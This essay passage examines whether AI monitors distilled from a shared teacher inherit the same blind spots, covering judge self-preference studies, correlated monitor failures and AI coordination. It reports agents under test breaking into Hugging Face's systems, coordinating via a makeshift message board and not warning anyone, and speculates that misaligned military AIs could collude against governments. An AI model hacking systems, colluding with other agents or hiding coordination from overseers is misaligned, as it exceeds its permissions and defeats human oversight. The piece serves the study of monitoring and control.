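A direct test, which none of the studies above ran, would involve training three base models from different developers as monitors. In one condition, all three would learn from the same teacher, and in the other, each would learn from a different but equally capable one. If the monitors with the same teacher more often missed the same harmful actions, the shared teacher would be responsible.

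### Judges that favour their own students

A judge model without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. The researchers caution that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks.

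In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model favours students trained on its own answers. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained one copy of a Mistral base model on each set of answers. Both teachers judged the two students' answers against each other. The favouritism score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both judges. A student that won 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other would average 50%, giving a score of 24%.

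| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Favouritism score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself a student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

The second row suggests that whatever the judge favors can survive two rounds of distillation almost intact. But the effect depends on the models. The score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 were the two teachers.

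Much of the favouritism seems to depend on style. In a follow-up test, rewriting the answers to remove the students' style roughly halved the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini. Mathematics questions showed the least bias. The judges could not reliably recognize their students' answers, so telling them to be impartial may not help. A monitor biased towards a familiar style might still detect a theft, but this experiment didn't test that.

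Later results on whether judge models favour their own family are mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes several studies that found this favouritism even after adjusting for the quality of the answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models built on Qwen favoured each other in 9 of 12 pairings, but if the pairings were independent, chance would produce 9 or more about 7% of the time. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen judge was harsher on its own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference in the three families it tested, and *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern among leading models judging answers about child safety.

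Using a judge from another family is still a sensible precaution. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that auditing a biased judge with a model from the same family recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The best outside auditor depended on the type of bias, so choosing another company's model is not enough.

### Reasons for less alarm

Students rarely inherit all of a trait, and the amount varies greatly between pairs of models. If each of the three monitors had an independent 50% chance of overlooking any action affected by the defect, all three would overlook only 0.6% of harmful actions because of it, instead of 5%. If they all inherited the same half of the defect, the figure would be 2.5%. The transfer ratio would be 0.5 in both cases, so experiments that test students one at a time can't distinguish them.

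Later training can also overwrite a trait, although safety training in Tang and Yen's experiment closed much more of the inherited gap in one student model than in another. Replacing the relevant training answers can work well, but companies are unlikely to correct a fault they don't know they share.

A teacher's good traits may spread too, as when students of ChatGPT became less toxic. Copying a careful model could even make a group of monitors safer despite making them more alike. Suppose it lowered each monitor's miss rate from 10% to 3%. Even if three monitors had identical blind spots, they would all miss the same harmful action at most 3% of the time, compared with 5% in the original example. Gorbett and colleagues' results also suggest that accuracy can matter more than independence. When models' judgements were read with probes instead of from their written answers, the share of false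 claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, entirely because the probes were more accurate. Still, a company that copies a model's skills can't count on also getting its good traits, such as refusals.

Shared faults could also be easier to find, because once a test exposes one in a single model, other companies will know what to look for. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider hiring, lending and criminal justice, and conclude that using one algorithm for all decisions of a kind is less problematic than critics suppose. Their argument does not easily extend to monitoring, where a second system is useful only if it detects what the first one missed.

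When every model has the same fault, people also can't detect it by looking for disagreement between models. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check needs no answer key. But a model that confidently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one will pass. The check caught between 30 and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers, depending on the dataset.

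The researchers also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims two models accepted. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim. On new datasets, detectors did so only 64 to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shared faults may therefore be no easier to find, although they are easier to fix everywhere once someone has found them.

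### Shared tendencies and coordinated action

Models with the same tendency can fail in the same way without any contact. To act together, they also need a way to communicate or predict each other's choices, and a reason to cooperate instead of reporting one another.

Drexler's argument is about collusion, so it could be correct and the three monitors could still fail. Rivalry makes a conspiracy harder to sustain, but it doesn't help an auditor see a problem it learned in training to overlook. Systems also don't need a common teacher to coordinate. *could a company overpower nations* suggests that severely misaligned systems running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate against both governments even if they had different goals. This is speculation, but it shows why different origins don't guarantee that systems will check each other.

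In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, about 700 of the 1,206 agents with available records took part, and the evaluator METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn people. The agents' similarity may help explain why none appears to have done so, but they could also communicate through an improvised message board, which Kovacs (2026) describes in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*. In response, OpenAI plans to train models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels.

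Distillation could make it easier for different companies' models to coordinate if students inherited a reluctance to report other agents, since fewer models would then report the coordination. None of the distillation experiments described here tested for that trait.
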